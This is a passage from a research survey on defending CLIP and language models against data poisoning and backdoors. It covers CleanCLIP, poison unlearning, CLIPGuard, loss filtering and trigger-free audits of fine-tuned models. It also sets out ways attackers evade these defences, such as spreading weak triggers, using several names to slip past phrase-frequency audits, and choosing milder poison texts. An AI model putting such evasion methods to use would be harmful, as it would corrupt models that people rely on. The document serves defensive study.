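CleanCLIP therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but a patch that still works on one image in ten is useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

The repair also takes a lot of clean data. With 10,000 pairs, the patch's success rate was still 53.0%, and 50,000 pairs only reduced it to 50.3%. The warping was much easier to remove, with a success rate of 0.16% after 10,000 pairs. The source of the data matters too. With 100,000 pairs from COCO instead of CC-3M, the patch's success rate was 29.3% and accuracy fell to about 15%. Pairs from SBU Captions lowered accuracy by about as much but reduced the success rate to 2.5%.

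The defender also needs to know that the data is clean. Bansal and colleagues assumed their copy of CC-3M was clean, but Huang and colleagues later found an accidental backdoor in the dataset.

Adding the second loss during poisoned pretraining, rather than afterwards, hardly helped against the visible patch, which still worked 90.7% of the time. CleanCLIP seems to need clean data, so it can't replace checking the training set.

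Supervised fine-tuning on labelled images was more thorough, leaving the first four backdoors in the table with success rates of at most 0.17%. But it turns CLIP's image network into an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of classes, so the model can no longer be used zero-shot.

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP only against backdoors, so their results don't show whether it also protects a single photograph against a targeted attack. Yao and colleagues report that their text attacks evade CleanCLIP. BadCLIP, an attack that Liang and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning, also withstands CleanCLIP.

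### Finding the poison in order to unlearn it

A defender can use CleanCLIP without knowing what the backdoor is. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, look for some of the poisoned pairs and then train the model to forget them. They assume the defender has the suspect training data and a clean CLIP model, such as OpenAI's.

The clean model scores how well each image matches its caption, and the defender sets aside the worst matches, about 1% of the data. Many of these are harmless pairs with bad captions. To separate them from the poison, the defender fine-tunes the poisoned model to match each set-aside image to its caption as closely as possible, while training normally on the rest. This strengthens the backdoor, which makes pairs with the trigger easier to identify. The defender then selects a small number of them and reverses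 what the model has learned from them, working on individual tokens to target the link to the trigger and leave as much as possible of the rest intact.

Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate 19% lower than that of the best earlier defence, and clean accuracy 2.57% higher. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. They give up some clean accuracy on the assumption that the attack success rate falls with it.

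The first step should also miss clean-label poison, because its captions match the images. Bansal and colleagues saw this with Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older method that also tries to detect and unlearn poison. It found 65% of the 1,500 pairs with a patch and a wrong caption, but only three of the 1,500 with correct captions. Even when it found 65%, the patch still worked 99.9% of the time.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) checks the poisoned CLIP with a segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects. If CLIP reports an umbrella in a picture and the segmentation model can't find one, something else in the picture may be a trigger for "umbrella". The defender then fine-tunes CLIP, using CleanCLIP's settings, on a small clean dataset with extra examples of the affected labels. The check found 87.4% to 90.1%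 of triggers in tests on two datasets. These figures measure detection, and a model can keep a backdoor after the defender has found most of its triggers.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

A user who reaches CLIP through an online service can't fine-tune it, but can still check each picture before trusting the result. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* does this by changing the description in the prompt and measuring how much the picture's similarity to the prompt changes. The similarity changes much less for a picture with a trigger than for an ordinary one, because the trigger dominates the picture's embedding.

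*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* goes further and tries to remove the trigger. Its method, CLIPGuard, needs only embeddings from the model. It divides the picture into a grid, often 8 by 8, and covers one cell at a time. For each cell i, it measures how far the embedding moves:

Δ_i = ‖f(x with cell i covered) − f(x)‖.

If covering one small cell moves the embedding a long way, that cell may contain a trigger. A segmentation model then outlines the objects in such cells, and CLIPGuard paints over each object with plausible background. It keeps the repainted version if the embedding moves a long way and the picture becomes much less similar to the classes that originally ranked highest.

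On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four common backdoors from 98.4% to 3.2%. Zero-shot accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.0% to 84.0%, presumably because the method sometimes paints over the object being identified. With an 8-by-8 grid, CLIPGuard took about 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10 and almost a second on larger ImageNet pictures.

The same paper tested the BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes. Without a defence, the attack worked 98.8% of the time. CleanCLIP reduced this to 61.1%. Of three later fine-tuning methods, CleanerCLIP reduced it to 19.9%, PAR to 30.4% and ABD to 49.6%. CLIPGuard reduced it to 2.1%.

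These comparisons are not fully reliable. CleanerCLIP and PAR have identical figures against BadCLIP, to two decimal places, on both datasets, which suggests a copying error. CLIPGuard's accuracy with a physical trigger on ImageNet is 52.4% in one table and 58.4% in another. The paper also describes CleanCLIP as a method that mixes and cuts together images, which is not how Bansal and colleagues describe it, so the version it tested may differ from theirs.

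The attacker in these tests poisoned 10% of the training images and didn't try to evade the defence. An attacker who knew about CLIPGuard might spread several weak triggers over the image so that covering one cell changes little. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* uses an ordinary part of the scene as its trigger, and painting that out would change what the image shows. A targeted attack leaves the chosen photograph unaltered, so there is no trigger to paint out.

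### A clean CLIP as an inspector

Zero-shot models can also help protect ordinary classifiers. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to check the labels of a suspect dataset. CLIP was never trained on those labels, so an attacker who changed them has not influenced it.

For each image x with label y, the defender computes

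−log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that CLIP gives to the label. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture labelled "cat", the score is about 0.1. If an attacker has labelled a picture of a dog as "cat" and CLIP gives that label a probability of 0.01, the score is 4.6.

Clean-label poison passes this test, so the defender also checks the suspect classifier's loss on each image after five epochs. A trigger is easy to learn, so images that contain one have an unusually low loss. The defender flags images as suspicious if they score high on the first test or low on the second. The defender then retrains the classifier on the clean images and trains it away from the labels of the suspicious ones, using CLIP's predictions as a guide to what those images show.

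On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, this reduced the average success rate of 11 backdoor attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The best of the eight other defences tested left an average success rate of 20.3%. The 11 attacks included three with clean labels and two that change only the labels.

Xu and colleagues report that the method still works if CLIP itself has a backdoor, and that the classifier doesn't inherit it. The method reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7% even with a CLIP model that was only 7.5% accurate. A model that inaccurate provides very little information about a label, so the other parts of the method were probably responsible for most of the reduction.

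This check should work best for things that people often mention in captions. CLIP can check whether a picture labelled "truck" shows a truck, but not whether a face in a company's access system belongs to the employee named on the label.

### Filtering and weaker training for language models

Wan and colleagues, whose poisoned examples trained a model to treat "James Bond" as a sign of approval, tested two defences of their own. The first removes training examples with a high loss. A model that has learned to recognise hostile reviews will tend to have a high loss on one labelled "positive". The attack is particularly exposed to this filter because its scoring rule favours texts for which the model gives the attacker's label a low probability p, and the loss on a one-word label, −log p, is high when p is low.

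An attacker can respond by choosing milder texts, but then needs more of them. In the simple word-counting model, a text with three mentions of the trigger and p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 and adds 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 to the trigger's weight. With p = 0.5, its loss is only 0.7, but it adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the attacker needs nearly twice as many texts. The defender has to apply the filter early, because a model that has already memorised the poison has a low loss on it.

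The second defence limits how much the model can learn, for example by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or using a smaller model. Smaller models learned the trigger more slowly. Wan and colleagues conclude that both defences give only moderate protection and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Filtering also discards unusual but correct examples, and limiting learning reduces what the model learns from clean data.

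Neither defence needs a list of classes, because a language model has a loss on any text. But the loss is most informative when an answer is clearly wrong. A poem that mentions a certain country is still a good poem, so a filter that removes high-loss examples would be unlikely to remove it.

*Instructions as Backdoors*, in which the trigger is a rewritten instruction, tested two remedies applied after poisoning. Training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, weakened the backdoor somewhat, and so did adding correct worked examples to the prompt. Feedback training may not be enough, since some backdoors survive clean post-training that never activates them. Worked examples can be added at the moment of use without access to the weights, but a user who adds them is no longer using the model zero-shot. They also require a few trustworthy examples of the task, which zero-shot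 users often lack.

### Auditing a model without a trigger

Trigger reconstruction has a counterpart for language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues rely on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned training examples. They sample a large amount of text from a model, collect recurring phrases and test whether any of them changes how the model behaves.

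In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran this method on four models with an ordinary trigger and 18 with the kind of poison that *PoisonForge* studied, which affects every request for one task. It flagged two of the four and none of the 18. Text sampled from each of the 18 contained fragments of the attacker's content, but the method had no trigger to reconstruct because the task itself activates the poison.

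Their own audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The auditor has a list of 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each, but doesn't know which task the attacker chose or what the attacker added.

The auditor first narrows down the list. The base model writes a short continuation of each prompt, and both models then read the same text. At each position, the auditor compares the probabilities p and q that the two models give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

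½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so it is zero when the models agree completely. The three tasks with the largest average divergence go on to the second stage.

Clean fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large divergence doesn't prove poisoning by itself. In the second stage, the auditor samples 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the audit reports that model as poisoned.

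The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 61 of 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified the right task for 45.

The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its summaries of conversations. When the researchers skipped the first stage and tested all 141 tasks, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models.

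The audit depends on the auditor's list of tasks, much as *Neural Cleanse* depends on a list of classes. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. A more varied training set also made the poisoned task harder to find. With 20 clean tasks in the training data, the audit judged 8 of 12 models correctly, but with 40 or 100 it judged at most two correctly. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought this back to 8, but required about three times as much sampling of answers.

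Attackers can also evade the search for repeated phrases by using several names for the same thing. If 90% of answers contain exactly one of five equally common names, each name appears in 18% of answers, far below the 60% threshold. One of the researchers' own attacks used five names and escaped detection. The audit also missed two of three successful attacks that added the word "Birds" to poems, because the base model already wrote about birds.

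Someone who uses a model zero-shot can run the audit without labelled data or access to the weights. But they need the original base model and the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens. A company that offers only a finished chatbot may provide neither.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate their training data or pretrained components. The National Law Review reports that, under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
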